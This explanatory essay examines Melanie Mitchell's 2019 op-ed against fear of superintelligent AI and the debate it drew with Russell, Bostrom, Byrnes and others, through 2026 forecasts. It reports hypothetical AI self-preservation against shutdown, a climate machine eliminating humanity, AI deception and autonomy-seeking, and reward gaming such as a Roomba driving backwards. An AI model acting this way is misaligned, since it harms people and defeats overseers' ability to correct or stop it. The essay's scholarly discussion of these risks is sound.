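# Melanie Mitchell's 2019 op-ed "We Shouldn't be Scared by 'Superintelligent A.I.'"

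## What did Mitchell argue in 2019, and against whom?

Melanie Mitchell's *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* is an opinion article published by the New York Times on 31 October 2019. Mitchell, a computer scientist, disputes the idea that a future machine could be far more intelligent than any human and still cause a catastrophe by misreading what people want. She argues that general intelligence, the ability to cope with a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, comes with common sense, values and many human limitations, so we should not expect a machine to be brilliant yet oblivious to what people mean. Other sceptics had instead argued that such machines were too distant to worry about, or that someone could always switch them off.

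Mitchell was responding to *Human Compatible*, a book that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had published earlier that October, along with an op-ed in the same newspaper. She names both in her second paragraph. She adapted part of her article from her own new book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*.

Mitchell and Russell both worked in AI. Mitchell was a professor at Portland State University and an external professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems. On Quanta Magazine's podcast *The Joy of x*, she recalled that she was teaching high school mathematics, unsure what to do next, when she read *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter about how minds can arise from brains. She also mentions Hofstadter in the op-ed. Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, where he founded the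 Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, and he wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. Mitchell also criticizes Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) became a bestseller. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Bostrom argued in the book that true artificial intelligence might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons. Mitchell jokingly calls Bostrom, Russell and those who agree with them the "superintelligentsia".

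### The case Mitchell was answering

"Superintelligence" has a fairly exact meaning in this debate. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, with social skills and general wisdom counted alongside scientific creativity. He left open what such an intellect is made of and whether it is conscious. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain, such as holding a real-time conversation. Mitchell quotes this definition, and its inclusion of wisdom and social skills is important to her argument.

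Russell's worry begins with what he calls the "standard model" of building AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine works out how best to achieve it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) traced the idea back to Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means, not ends. For example, a route-finder looks for the sequence of steps with the lowest cost. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and reward, looks for the way of acting with the largest expected total reward, counting later rewards for less. In both cases the designers choose the cost or reward, and nothing in the procedure checks whether they chose well.

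Russell thinks people will usually give a machine the wrong objective, because they cannot write down everything they care about. A weak machine with an incomplete objective does little harm because it has few ways to act on the world. A more capable machine can search through many more plans, and the plan that scores best may harm something its designers forgot to mention. Russell's example is a superintelligent climate-control system that is told to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and does so by reducing the human population to zero. The system would be working correctly toward its objective, which included nothing about people. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article drawn from a chapter of Russell's book, gave a milder example that had already happened, in which social-media algorithms raised click-through rates by manipulating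 what their users preferred.

The mistake is also harder to correct in a more competent machine. A machine can pursue almost any objective better if it keeps running, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off even if nobody designed it to want to survive. Bostrom (2012) generalized this point as "instrumental convergence" in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that some intermediate aims, such as self-preservation and keeping one's present goals, are useful for nearly any final goal, and that a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice this.

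The orthogonality thesis explains why a superintelligent machine might carry out a plan to kill everyone even if it could see that its makers never intended this. Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that a mind of almost any degree of intelligence could have almost any goal, including counting grains of sand or making paperclips. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which does not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver.

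Bostrom qualifies the thesis in two ways. By "intelligence" he means something like skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and he sets aside richer notions of reason that might include sensitivity to what is worth wanting. He also says in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligent machine whatever goal they liked.

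The rest of the case is about timing. As Mitchell reports it, Bostrom, Russell and others hold that even a small probability of superintelligence in the foreseeable future justifies preparing now, given the stakes. As with insurance, a small chance of an enormous loss is still a large expected loss. The loss here is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic narrowing of humanity's prospects, which Bostrom regarded as "a plausible default outcome" of creating superintelligence. Russell also had an argument that does not depend on small probabilities. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take. He was replying to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared fear of superintelligence to worrying about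 overpopulation on Mars.

Russell proposes building machines to serve human preferences instead of giving them fixed objectives. The machines would remain uncertain about those preferences and have to learn them from what people do and say. Such a machine has reason to accept correction and to let people switch it off, since their wish to do so is evidence that it has got something wrong. In her op-ed, Mitchell disputes the view of machines that makes this proposal seem necessary, but she does not discuss the proposal itself.

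### AI in 2019

By 2019, programs had beaten the world champions at chess (in 1997) and Go (in 2017), and neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of numerical connections, had greatly improved image recognition, speech recognition and translation. But small changes to their input could make these systems fail. *AI can't do common sense* (2019), a blog post, reproduces parts of an interview that Mitchell gave to the physicist Sean Carroll that October, in which she described several such failures. Researchers trained a network to recognise fire trucks, then pasted the trucks into pictures upside down or up in the sky, and the network misclassified them. Another program had learned to play the Atari game Breakout at a superhuman level using only the pixels on the screen. When a different group moved the paddle up by two pixels, the program could not play at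 all. Mitchell thought it had never learned the concept of a paddle as an object. She also said that self-driving cars kept braking for things that no human driver would consider obstacles.

Language models now offer a test of Mitchell's claims that nobody could run in 2019, when the models were at an early stage. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in stages that year, could continue a prompt in fluent English for a few paragraphs before becoming incoherent. When Carroll asked Mitchell what AI might look like in fifty years, she said she could imagine "much better chatbots", and faked images and video good enough to be terrifying.

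Mitchell and Russell disagreed much less about existing AI systems than about what a really capable one would be like. Three years later, Russell was still describing current systems' understanding of language as "brittle and often parrot-like", and he thought it too optimistic to suppose that more data and computing power would be enough to produce general-purpose AI. He expected the field to swing back towards logic and probability theory.

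### The six claims

Mitchell begins by describing the view she rejects. Her opponents, she writes, imagine that a machine with general intelligence would quickly read everything ever written, use its logical abilities to make discoveries that increased its own powers, and so become superintelligent. It would have none of the slowness, emotion, bias or need for sleep that hold people back, and it would match and then surpass the flexibility of a human mind while keeping the speed and precision of a computer. Yet, as the climate example shows, it would lack ordinary common sense. Mitchell makes six claims against this view, with very different degrees of confidence.

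1. Human intelligence is "a strongly integrated system". Emotions, desires and a sense of selfhood and autonomy belong to it and cannot easily be separated from the rest. Mitchell asserts this flatly.

2. If anyone ever builds a generally intelligent AI, its objectives will not be easily "inserted" or "aligned" (that is, made to match what people want). They will develop along with its other qualities, because it will be embedded in human society and culture. This too is a flat assertion, though the word "easily" leaves a little room.

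3. Common sense, values and social judgment will temper the way the machine pursues its objectives. Mitchell offers no hedge here. These are things, she writes, "without which general intelligence cannot exist".

4. Superintelligence without humanlike limitations "may be a myth". The supposed defects of human thinking evolved in large part so that people could live in groups, and they may be what makes us general thinkers instead of "narrow savants". Here the hedges come thick and fast: "It seems likely to me", "It's possible", and finally "I can't prove it, but I believe".

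5. General AI will take "many decades, if not centuries". This sits inside a parenthesis, with no hedge and no argument.

6. Without more insight into the nature of intelligence, speculation about aligning superintelligent machines belongs to science fiction and cannot be a basis for AI policy. The verdict is firm, but it has a condition attached, and better understanding could in principle lift it.

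Her book takes the same position. In passages collected in Goodreads' *Artificial Intelligence Quotes*, she writes that "a pile of narrow intelligences will never add up to a general intelligence", because generality depends on how abilities are integrated, not on how many there are, and she puts superintelligence "far down the list" of near-term worries about AI. The op-ed makes a stronger claim, since a worry can be a low priority in the near term and still deserve some policy.

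### Can a thinking computer add fast?

Mitchell supports claim 4, that a mind without human limitations may be a myth, mainly with a question from *Gödel, Escher, Bach*: "Will a thinking computer be able to add fast?" Hofstadter answered "perhaps not", which sounds absurd because adding fast is what computers do best.

Hofstadter distinguished the brain's neurons, which carry out a great deal of intricate calculation every second, from the higher "symbol level" of concepts and intentions at which a person thinks. A person cannot hand a column of figures to the neurons and read off the total. Someone adding up a grocery bill has to do it slowly, with concepts learned at school, even though their neurons are doing far harder calculations the whole time. Hofstadter thought this was lucky, because if the symbol level could reach into the neurons doing its thinking, we would get "addle-brained".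 He then asked why an intelligent program should be any different.

Mitchell applies Hofstadter's argument to superintelligence. A thinking computer would presumably contain circuits for fast arithmetic, but it would have no more conscious access to them than we have to our neurons. If Hofstadter is right, a machine would not automatically keep a computer's advantages once it started to think. Mitchell's opponents more or less assume that it would. Russell, for example, expects a general-purpose AI to surpass people in many areas almost as soon as it exists, because of computers' "massive speed, memory, and input bandwidth advantages."

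The passage is an analogy, as Mitchell signals with "presumably," and it concerns only direct access. People who can't add fast in their heads use calculators, and Hofstadter's reasoning doesn't rule out a thinking machine doing the same, perhaps through a much faster connection than human hands.

Hofstadter's answer comes from a list of speculations, and another item on the list went badly. Asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone, he guessed that there would not, or at least that any such program would be generally intelligent and might announce that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, wrote about this guess after the first match between IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and the world champion Garry Kasparov. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, considered it thoroughly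 disproved. Deep Blue played at an extraordinary level and could not have told anyone what checkmate was. Davis nonetheless thought Hofstadter "profoundly right" about something deeper, namely the value of being able to step outside a game and look at it from above. Kasparov had done exactly that, found where the program was weak and won the match. (Deep Blue won the rematch in 1997.)

The chess failure does not refute the answer about adding, because Deep Blue showed only that a narrow skill can exist without general intelligence. Claim 4 is that general intelligence cannot exist without certain limits. But both guesses, about chess and about these limits, came from the same sort of intuition about which mental abilities must occur together, and that intuition had been wrong at least once.

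### How the claims hang together

Mitchell's argument rests on Claim 1, which is about the integration of human intelligence. She extends the claim to machines with only the word "Similarly". Bostrom would object to this step, because he pictures all human minds as a small, tight cluster in a vast space of possible minds, where even Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. If he is right, a feature common to every human being may be an accident of how our species came about. Mitchell needs a reason to think that any general intelligence would have to be integrated in the same way, and the closest she comes to giving one is her expectation that it would develop within human society.

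Claim 2, that a machine's objectives will develop rather than be inserted, contradicts Russell, who holds that the dangerous objectives "will be ones that we ourselves have inserted". By itself, however, the claim is not reassuring. If designers cannot easily choose what an advanced machine will pursue, that seems to be a reason for more concern about alignment, and someone who shared Russell's fears could readily accept it.

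So the reassurance has to come from claim 3, that common sense and social judgment will temper the machine's pursuit of its goals. Here Mitchell makes her best use of Bostrom's own 1998 definition, under which a superintelligence exceeds us in general wisdom and social skills. The climate-control system that solves global warming by removing everyone shows neither, so it would not be superintelligent in that sense. Her point has less force against his 2012 paper, where intelligence means skill at reaching goals and an agent may have plenty of it while lacking other things we would call wisdom.

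Even under the older definition, "would know better" can mean either knowing what people value or caring about it, and critics soon distinguished the two. Russell had answered a version of claim 3 before Mitchell published hers. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would understand the trouble it was causing. Russell replied that the machine might well understand the trouble, but that if the goals people gave it left those problems out, they would be "none of its concern".

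Claim 4, on limitations, does not depend on claim 3. If a general AI had to be about as slow, biased and distractible as a person, it might have terrible aims and still be no more able to depopulate the planet than a person with the same aims. If only claim 3 is true, the machine could be enormously capable but would use its abilities sensibly. Either claim, if true, would seriously weaken Russell's climate story. It is odd that Mitchell hedges one so carefully and the other not at all. Both are claims that general intelligence cannot exist without some further ingredient, and she had no more proof for common sense than for bias and emotion.

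Nothing else in the op-ed implies the timescale in claim 5, except loosely, since a complicated thing should take a long time to build. Forecasts on the other side were much shorter. In 1998, Bostrom made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century, and much of it was arithmetic about hardware. He estimated that the brain's roughly 10^11 neurons, each with 5,000 connections firing about a hundred times a second, perform up to about 10^17 operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2015 or 2024, depending on how fast chips improved. He recognized that software was a separate problem, which he thought learning methods copied from the brain might solve. Mitchell objects to this kind of confidence when she says such forecasts "underestimate the complexity" of human-level intelligence.

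Mitchell's other claims could support claim 6, her conclusion about policy, in two ways. Policymakers might ignore superintelligence because it is centuries away (claim 5), which is the argument Russell's asteroid analogy is meant to answer. Or they might ignore it because the idea of the dangerous machine is confused, which requires claims 3 and 4. The second argument is more interesting, but it requires a lot of certainty, because those who want to prepare early say that even a small chance of disaster is reason enough. Mitchell's "I can't prove it" leaves open that small chance. To rule it out, she would need claim 3 to be true as she states it, without exception.

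## What did critics reply, and how did Mitchell develop the argument?

Neither Russell nor anyone else seems to have published a direct reply to the op-ed in late 2019 or 2020. The objections that became well known were to things Mitchell said or wrote later, in two public debates, a paper and a magazine column. She repeated the argument in all of them, changing parts of it over time. Some of the objections apply equally to the op-ed, while others concern claims she added later.

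### Two meanings of "intelligent"

Mitchell and Russell debated in February 2021 on a podcast from Munk Debates, a Canadian debate series. Russell argued for the motion that the pursuit of "true AI" is one of the era's great existential risks, and Mitchell argued against it.

According to Alex Flint's *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* (2021), Mitchell argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean when they give it incomplete instructions. She said a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to do a simple task would lack the common sense ordinary people have, so it would be a mistake to call its intelligence superhuman. Russell answered with the orthogonality thesis and the difficulty of writing down everything people care about.

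Flint thought Russell and Mitchell were using the word "intelligence" for two different things. Russell meant the ability to steer the future flexibly towards many different goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to being friendly or helpful. Flint had some sympathy for her usage. A corporation that very effectively pursues a rigid, short-sighted goal is powerful, but we might hesitate to call it intelligent, and we might well use the word for a dog or horse that has a close rapport with its owner. He wished the two had noticed the difference and had asked whether machines intelligent in Russell's sense, but not in Mitchell's, pose an existential risk.

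Flint's question is better than the one they debated, because a climate machine that depopulates the Earth does the same damage whatever we call it. But his reading makes Mitchell's position sound more like a dispute about words than it is. In the op-ed, she also makes the factual claim that nobody could develop Russell's kind of intelligence to a high level without the qualities she has in mind. If she is right, a machine with only Russell's kind of intelligence would stay narrow, and the answer to Flint's question would be no. Her claim needs evidence about how minds work, and she offered some that spring.

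### Does intelligence need a body and emotions?

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, asked why AI researchers keep making overconfident predictions. She blamed four fallacies:

1. Progress on a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence.
2. What is easy for people will be easy for machines.
3. Words like "learn" and "understand" describe programs accurately.
4. Intelligence is all in the brain.

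Her criticism of Bostrom and Russell comes under the fourth and repeats some of the op-ed almost word for word. She adds evidence from embodied cognition, a research programme that holds that thinking depends on the body as well as the brain. She cites findings that the brain structures that control thought are richly connected to those that control sensing and movement, and that people understand many abstract ideas through physical ones, as everyday metaphors suggest. She also relates this research to the idea that emotions and "irrational" biases help to make intelligence possible.

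The paper is more cautious than the op-ed. Mitchell's reassurance in 2019 depended on her claim that general intelligence "cannot exist" without common sense, values and social judgment. In 2021 she wrote only that it is "not at all clear" that such attributes can be separated, and her closing list of open questions includes how far researchers can disentangle biases, emotions, objectives and embodiment.

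Nearly all of this evidence is about humans. Mitchell came closest to explaining why it should apply to machines in a March 2021 talk at the Santa Fe Institute, summarized in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021). In the talk, she added a fifth fallacy, the idea that we can describe intelligence "purely", without reference to the limitations, biases and goals of a particular kind of agent. Human learning depends on motives such as curiosity, on tricks such as watching where other people look, and on aims such as cooperation and imitation. Mitchell thought it too hasty to dismiss these as peculiarities of human design, because any generally intelligent system might need them to some degree.

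This is the right kind of argument, because different designs may have to solve the same problem in the same way. But it shows only that her opponents have assumed something without proof. Some items on the list are also more reassuring than others. A machine might need curiosity and imitation to learn about the world but have no need for kindness.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who spoke next at the workshop, was more worried about artificial agents. He argued that they are hard to control because they have reasons to deceive, withhold information and secure their own autonomy. He wanted AI systems to propose solutions and leave people to choose among them. Mitchell lists "a strong sense of selfhood and autonomy" among the attributes that may be inseparable from intelligence. If she is right, Dennett's advice becomes harder to follow, because a sufficiently intelligent system would have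 the autonomy he wanted to avoid.

Readers of the paper made similar points. Eevee (2021) shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum in a post also titled *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, and accepted that general AI might be harder to build than expected. But Eevee doubted that it would have to resemble a human mind, and added that emotions might make it more dangerous. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied to the post that embodied cognition was "a very slippery concept". Ngo argued that if it means that concepts draw on more than one sense, CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on both images and text, already qualifies. If it means that thought goes together with perception and action, reinforcement learning agents already perceive and act.

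Ngo then agreed with Mitchell that early descriptions of AI as "purely rational" were misguided, and he found it plausible that advanced AIs would have emotions, cultural biases, a sense of self and a commonsense understanding of the world. But "none of these directly solves the problem of misaligned goals", he wrote. He argued that sociopaths have all these traits, and we would not want them to have superhuman intelligence. This reply damages Mitchell's argument because Ngo accepts that intelligence is integrated, in machines as well as people, and still rejects her conclusion that we shouldn't be scared by superintelligent AI.

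*Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* found the paper flawed but valuable, and reported that Reddit's machine-learning forum was "pretty harsh" on it.

### Goals that nobody inserted

Mitchell took up alignment directly in December 2022, in the Quanta Magazine article *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* She opens with minor cases of machines failing to do what people meant. In one, a programmer wanted his Roomba vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalized front-bumper collisions, and the Roomba learned to drive backwards.

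In the column she traces the disagreement to Russell's definition of intelligence, which is roughly choosing actions that can be expected to achieve one's objectives, given what one has perceived. She writes that anyone who accepts this definition, and also believes that people could give a superintelligent machine any goal and that it would do anything to achieve that goal, will agree with Russell about the danger. This is close to Flint's diagnosis, except that Mitchell thinks the definition is wrong about how intelligence works.

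She also discussed inverse reinforcement learning, a kind of remedy that the op-ed had left out. In this approach, the machine watches people and infers what they want, instead of being given an objective to maximize. Researchers had used such methods to teach machines to play video games, and had taught simulated robots to do backflips by having people choose the best of several attempts. Mitchell doubted that these methods could teach kindness or good behaviour. Even truthfulness is complicated, since we sometimes want an assistant to hold back the truth to protect someone's privacy or safety. She thought machines would first have to grasp humanlike concepts, which she called AI's most important open problem.

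She then restates claim 2 of the op-ed, that a generally intelligent system's goals would probably have to develop "as a result of its own social and cultural upbringing", as ours do. Her conclusion about alignment is softer than in 2019, when she said speculation about aligning superintelligent machines belonged in science fiction. She now calls for a scientific theory of intelligence so that researchers can define the problem properly and then solve it.

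One critic complained online that Mitchell had misunderstood the case for worrying, which does not assume that people can insert any goal they like into an AI. Much of the risk comes from nobody knowing how to insert one. The complaint is a little unfair to Mitchell, who took the word "insert" from Russell, and the same critic admitted that her version of the paperclip story was faithful to Bostrom's book. But the objection weakens her argument even if she described her opponents correctly.

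If claim 2 is true and a climate machine's objectives develop during training, through contact with human culture, its designers choose the training but do not directly choose those objectives. Russell's original fear, that someone will write down an incomplete objective, then matters less. But somebody can read a written objective before switching the machine on and notice that it leaves people out. Designers would have to infer a learned objective from the machine's behaviour, and the machine may behave well in every situation they think to test.

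The comparison with upbringing has the same difficulty. A commenter on Flint's post pointed out that people can grow up to want something other than what their parents hoped for, and keep wanting it. They may still understand their parents perfectly well. Human children also start with social instincts, which Mitchell says evolved so that people could live in groups. A machine brought up on human culture might not start with anything similar.

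### Knowing and caring

Mitchell's second Munk debate took place on 22 June 2023 at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) gives the motion as "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio of the Montreal research institute Mila and Max Tegmark of MIT argued for the motion, and Mitchell and Yann LeCun of Meta argued against it.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* reports a three-point swing against the motion, so Mitchell and LeCun won under the series' rules, though most of the audience still agreed with the other side. Munk Debates (2023) also reported that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but a net swing cannot show how many people did so, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

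Mitchell denied that AI posed an existential threat in the foreseeable future. She also said, in both her opening and closing statements, that even discussing the possibility was a dangerous distraction from present harms such as bias and misinformation, an argument she had not made in the op-ed.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who worries about AI risk, sorted sceptics' arguments into six groups in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). Mitchell's main point matches one of his technical objections, "If AI is as Capable as You Say, it Will not Make Dumb Mistakes". The op-ed's remark that general AI is decades or centuries away and the argument from distraction both fall under "priorities". If the technical objection is right, the danger isn't real, but an objection about priorities is a reason to work on something else only if the danger is small or distant.

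Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made the same complaint about the distraction argument after the debate. He also set out four propositions that he would try to persuade Mitchell of, two of them about time. One is that nobody should be 99% confident that a given advance in AI is more than 30 years away, because 30 years earlier deep learning had been a backwater and people bragged about home computers with 8 MB of memory. The other is that 30 years is still part of the foreseeable future, as people who plan infrastructure or save for retirement already assume.

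He also says that something can be an existential risk even if nobody has a tested mathematical model of it. If astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships approaching the Earth, we would take the danger seriously without being able to calculate its probability. This bears on the op-ed's claim 6, that superintelligence should stay out of policy until we understand intelligence better. Poor understanding is a reason to distrust both detailed predictions of disaster and predictions that everything will be fine.

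In his remaining proposition, which addresses the op-ed's central argument, Byrnes says that "common sense" covers two things. Factual common sense is knowledge of how the world and people work, such as knowing that mice are smaller than elephants or that people disapprove of murder. Normative common sense is being moved to act on what people ordinarily regard as right, for example by not murdering a friend to take his belongings. A high-functioning sociopath may have plenty of factual common sense but little of the normative kind, and Byrnes expected the same of AI unless researchers worked specifically to prevent it.

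Mitchell had come close to this distinction in her 2021 paper but did not draw it. She wrote that common sense includes using our knowledge to recognize situations, predict what will happen and "guide our actions". The last of these sounds normative, but when she listed what machines would need for common sense, she named knowledge of space, time, causality, objects and other agents, along with abstraction and analogy. A machine could have all of these and use them to plan how to get past human resistance.

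### The climate machine in three versions

The distinction gives three ways to tell Russell's story of the climate-control system that removes humanity.

In the first version, the machine does not know that people would object. The op-ed rules this out. A machine that intends to get rid of eight billion people has to predict how they will resist, and it can hardly do that without knowing that they want to live. Russell's account also requires this knowledge. When people suggest simply switching a dangerous machine off, he answers that a superintelligent machine "will already have thought of that possibility" and taken steps to prevent it. A machine that expects people to try to switch it off knows that they object to its plan. Cruder systems could still kill people through ignorance, but they would not be the superintelligence that Mitchell and Russell disagree about.

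In the second version, the machine knows that people would object but does not care. It may understand exactly what its designers meant and be able to explain why they would be horrified, but it treats these facts only as obstacles. Mitchell needs an argument against this version, but in the op-ed she only asserts that general intelligence requires values and social judgment. She could refuse to call the machine intelligent, as she did in the first Munk debate, but it would still carry out its plan.

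*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) notes that Derek Parfit and Peter Singer hoped that the capacity for reasoning about means might lead to real moral insight. In his orthogonality thesis, Bostrom sides with David Hume, who held that such reasoning is compatible with any final end. Parfit and Singer's view would help Mitchell's argument, but it is hard to reconcile with her own account, which traces human values to emotion, evolution and culture. If values come from these sources, a machine could reason superbly and still lack them, unless it also shared something like our emotions or our upbringing.

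In the third version, the machine knows that people would object, and it cares. It looks for another way to remove the carbon dioxide, or it asks. Mitchell expects this kind of machine, and alignment researchers are trying to build roughly the same thing. She and the researchers disagree about whether concern for people's objections comes with general intelligence or takes separate work. Much still depends on how strongly the machine cares. Mitchell says that common sense and values would "temper" its pursuit of its objectives, but people with ordinary values sometimes do terrible things when they want something badly enough.

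Mitchell has a stronger case against the second version if she claims only that it is unlikely. Humans are the only general intelligences we know, and in humans knowledge and motivation develop together. A child learns what other people value partly by wanting their approval and wanting to join in what they do. The orthogonality thesis is that a mind could have the knowledge without the motivation, but we can infer very little from that about how often real development would produce such a mind.

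Engineers also do not pick minds at random. Yampolskiy includes an objection from the sceptic Kruel, who argued that to survive research and the market, each new generation of AI has to be better than other products at understanding and doing what people mean. Yampolskiy replies that better does not mean perfect, and that most existing software shows how much poor quality survives.

Byrnes himself later gave Mitchell's side some support. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he connects the belief that alignment is hard with the belief that advanced AI will lack what he calls "Approval Reward", the motive that makes people care what others think of them. He grants that large language models behave in some ways as if they had this motive, because imitating humans shapes them so much. If general AI grows out of such models, learning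 from human writing might play part of the role that Mitchell gave to upbringing, though her op-ed did not describe such a mechanism.

This would be a good reason to think the second version of the story is less likely, though still possible, at least for machines built by imitation. Sociopaths also grow up in human society, and they learn what other people value without coming to care about it in the usual way.

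## Have language models borne out the claims about machine intelligence?

We can check three of Mitchell's claims against large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text by training on a vast body of human writing. The timescale in claim 5 is the simplest to check. It is harder to test claim 1, that intelligence cannot easily be separated from emotions, desires and a sense of self, and claim 4, that intelligence may need humanlike limitations.

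### Decades or centuries?

When Mitchell wrote that general AI would take "many decades, if not centuries", she knew that some well-informed people disagreed. Her 2019 book describes a 2014 meeting at Google where several researchers predicted human-level AI within about 30 years. She had thought it would not arrive within a century, and the meeting made her ask whether she had underestimated AI.

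The Google researchers' guess is now fairly close to the middle of expert opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a poll of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). The institute defined artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile human professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. They then gave the year they would expect this to happen, assuming it did.

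The median expert gave the milestone an 80% chance of coming this century. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047. Without the assumption that the milestone comes this century, the experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts even odds somewhere in the 2050s or early 2060s. That fits "many decades" fairly well but "centuries" poorly, since the forecasts leave only a 20% chance that the milestone comes after 2100 or never.

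The institute ran the poll from 20 April to 11 May 2026, before the autumn's results in mathematics. Another of the panel's forecasts was nearly reached before the poll closed. The panel had predicted the length of the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. That length was 1.5 hours when polling began, and the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR, the organization that runs this test, reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

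In November some forecasters greatly shortened their AI timelines because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to the summary in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and perhaps 80% of the current acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues, who belong to a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably become good enough in 2027 that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AIs better than top experts at virtually all tasks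 will arrive before 2028.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained why a doubling in the pace of AI progress could matter so much. Progress in AI comes from more computing power and from better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights them equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies researchers' labour about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, the naive extrapolation leads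 to superintelligence within a year.

The public evidence for all this is thin. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from Lifland and colleagues' model had put the probability of a speed-up this large by November at under 4%, and they have not settled on what was wrong with the model. Their surprise is a good reason to forecast an earlier date, but also a reason to be wary of the new forecast.

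Mitchell remains sceptical of such predictions. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, she recalls that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would do any human work within twenty years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, said people should stop training radiologists, who are now in short supply. She argues that forecasters rely too much on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and treat jobs as collections of separate tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone is also based on tasks, so an AI could reach it and still lack abilities that Mitchell considers essential. But her objection applies to confident forecasts in general, including the forecast of "many decades, if not centuries".

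### Breadth without a self

One speculation the op-ed attributed to its opponents was that a machine would quickly read everything humanity had ever written. Language models now learn from a large share of human writing. In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, a Quanta Magazine podcast interview released in August 2026, Mitchell said of what this training had achieved, "I never would've dreamed it."

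The host, Steven Strogatz, reminded Mitchell that she had once said machines could not transfer their brilliance beyond the domain they were trained on. She answered that she had been talking about a program that played an Atari game. A language model trained on "everything" may not have to transfer anything, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a problem is new to it because they do not know what was in its training data. Strogatz asked about the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős had left open. An AI had recently solved it by combining two areas of mathematics in an unfamiliar way. Mitchell considered this creative, though she wondered how many failed approaches the model had tried first.

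An October result is harder to attribute to a lucky combination of known ideas. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version that a computer can check. The result implies that for many optimization problems, no fast algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximations, on the usual assumption that certain hard problems have no fast solution. One such problem is to divide a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 88% of the best possible result, and under the same assumption no fast method can guarantee more. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction.

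This is first-rate original work, but mathematics suits language models unusually well. Much of it is written down, and a proof can be checked without knowing anything about people. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence also requires social skills, and Mitchell relied on that requirement when she argued that we shouldn't be scared.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested one such skill, persuasion, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A system that can do this must have learned a lot about what moves people. But the same skill can serve a good cause or a bad one, so the result shows little about general wisdom, which Bostrom listed separately.

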